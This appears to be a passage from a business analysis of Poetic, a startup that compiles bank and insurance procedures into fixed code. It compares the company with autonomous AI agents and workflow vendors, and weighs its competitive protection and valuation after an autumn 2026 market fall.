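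Large companies have also begun giving agents to the staff whose procedures Poetic wants to compile. The newsletter ai4fis reports that the insurer Allianz is providing 50,000 seats of Anthropic's Cowork to underwriters and claims staff. The bank BNY has built "digital coworkers", which appear in the company address book and take assignments as employees do.

### Anthropic's case for delegating

At a conference in New York in June, Anthropic's head of banking gave bankers almost the opposite advice to Wagner's. The advice, covered in *Stop prompting, start delegating* (Ni, 2026), was to give an agent a whole job, as a manager would, instead of asking it one question at a time. The speaker sees the future as agents that operate autonomously alongside employees.

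An agent can handle unusual cases that would stop a compiled program. It may also improve whenever a better model comes out, while a compiled rule stays the same. The agents that Anthropic launched in May used Claude Opus 4.7, and the company has released stronger models since.

Agents can also be quicker to set up. Nicholas Lin, who runs Anthropic's financial-services products, told Axios that he wanted to shorten deployment "from months to days" (*Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street*, 2026). Poetic says it needed five weeks at SoFi.

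But someone still has to teach the agent the bank's unwritten rules, even if the software is ready quickly. Delegating to the agent works best when an employee reviews the result anyway, as with a draft report or a summary of an insurance file. It works less well for refusing refunds or locking accounts, because a bank needs to apply the same rule to every customer and may have to prove which rule it used.

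### Older automation and large software firms

UiPath became known for software robots that click through screens as a person would. In 2025 it launched Maestro, which coordinates robots, AI agents and people in one process. When one of theCUBE's hosts told Wagner that UiPath was becoming less deterministic, she didn't pursue the point, but it supports her argument, because adding more agents would give UiPath's customers more flexibility along with some of the inconsistency that Poetic promises to remove. Poetic's staff includes leaders from UiPath, so it presumably knows the older approach well.

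Pegasystems (Pega) is a closer rival. It has sold workflow software to banks for decades, including a product for card disputes. Its Blueprint tool uses AI to draft a workflow from a description or from documents about an old system. Pega's founder, Alan Trefler, argues that people should use AI to reason while they design a process, and that fixed workflows should then run it. This is very close to Wagner's argument that AI should be a compiler. Poetic differs mainly in that it learns from experts' corrections and uses AI to repair its code. A bank that already runs its disputes on Pega might not think those differences justify a new supplier.

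Large software firms are also mixing fixed steps with agents. Salesforce introduced Agent Script in October 2025, which lets a company specify which parts of an agent's work must always happen the same way. Camunda, which makes workflow software, argues that such software was always the right layer for controlling agents, according to a Rework headline from June 2026. Other Rework headlines from the same day report that SAP is offering 200 agents, and that ServiceNow and Accenture are using forward-deployed engineers to get agents into daily use.

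Poetic's combination of written procedures, fixed steps and on-site engineers is becoming common among its competitors. Their software already runs in many of the offices that Poetic wants to enter, which gives them an advantage in distribution. But they sell to every industry and may not spend weeks learning how one bank handles replaced cards.

### Specialists and newer startups

Some competitors specialize in a narrower field. Sixfold, which sells AI to insurers, reads submissions from brokers, compares them with the insurer's own guidelines and writes a summary for the underwriter. This overlaps with what Poetic seems to do at AIG. Lorikeet's system for card disputes similarly overlaps with Poetic's work at Chime. A specialist can build the rules of its field into a product once and sell it many times, while Poetic learns each customer's procedure from scratch.

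New companies are also adopting much of Poetic's pitch. Dina (2026) reported in *Kanu AI exits stealth with $11.7m to turn workflows into software* that Kanu AI came out of stealth on 1 October with $11.7 million. It promises to turn the way a company's staff work into software the company owns. Ownership could appeal to banks, because Poetic hasn't said whether customers can keep using their code after they leave.

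### What could protect Poetic

General coding agents can write and maintain similar scripts, so Poetic's code alone is weak protection against competitors, and that protection will weaken as agents improve.

The English document behind the code is much more valuable than the code itself, since the bank's experts spent weeks supplying its rules. But it describes the bank's own process, and the bank can read it. Unless Poetic's contract forbids it, the bank could give the finished document to Claude or ChatGPT and ask for new code. Poetic may therefore be easier to replace once the document, the hardest part of the job, is finished.

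To switch, the bank would still have to connect the new code to its systems, run it beside the old code, have experts review at least 300 cases and explain the change to its compliance staff. Few banks would do this to save $100,000 a year, but many might do it to save $1 million. Poetic's protection against losing customers therefore depends partly on how much it charges, which isn't public.

Some banks may also value a supplier that doesn't rely on a single AI company. PYMNTS reports that regulators are beginning to treat dependence on a few AI providers as a problem for the banking system. When a model provider has an outage or withdraws a model, an agent stops, while compiled code keeps running except for any steps that call a model. Poetic could probably also change the model that writes its code without changing the code already in use.

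The sales-software company Clay shows how a specialist might work alongside general agents. Its customers already split their usage about equally between Clay's own agent and outside ones such as Claude Code, according to Latent Space's *How Clay Builds GTM Agents*, and Clay wants them to get similar results either way. Poetic could similarly work with a bank's general agent, which would receive the customer's complaint, pass the $40 dispute to Poetic's tested code, and take over if the code couldn't finish the case.

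Poetic's strongest protection against competitors is probably its experience. An engineer who has automated disputes at one bank knows to ask the next bank whether it counts claims by customer or by card, even if Poetic keeps none of the first bank's data. A general agent could learn to ask these questions, but someone would still have to persuade a specialist to spend weeks answering them. This is also the part of the business most like consulting, which is a drawback for the investors.

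### Since the launch

Poetic appears to have announced no new funding, customers or results between July and early December 2026. That isn't a bad sign in itself, since a private company with plenty of cash has little need for publicity.

The market has changed more than the public information about Poetic. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn, and some private investors became more cautious. At the end of October, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target by $10 billion. Even so, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion a week later.

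A fall in the stock market affects what the next buyers of a startup's shares will pay, though its official valuation stays the same until it sells more shares. If those buyers paid a quarter less for each dollar of revenue than in June, Poetic would be worth $375 million on the same revenue. It would need a third more revenue to get back to $500 million, which a fast-growing startup could manage in a few months.

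Poetic can probably also wait for a better market. If it raised about $45 million in new cash, as the breakdown of its shares suggests, that would pay 80 people $250,000 a year each for more than two years, even with no revenue. A bigger danger is that banks might react to the fall by cutting their AI budgets. Poetic's promise of lower running costs could then help it, but a bank that is cutting back may be reluctant to start a project that takes up its best investigators for weeks.
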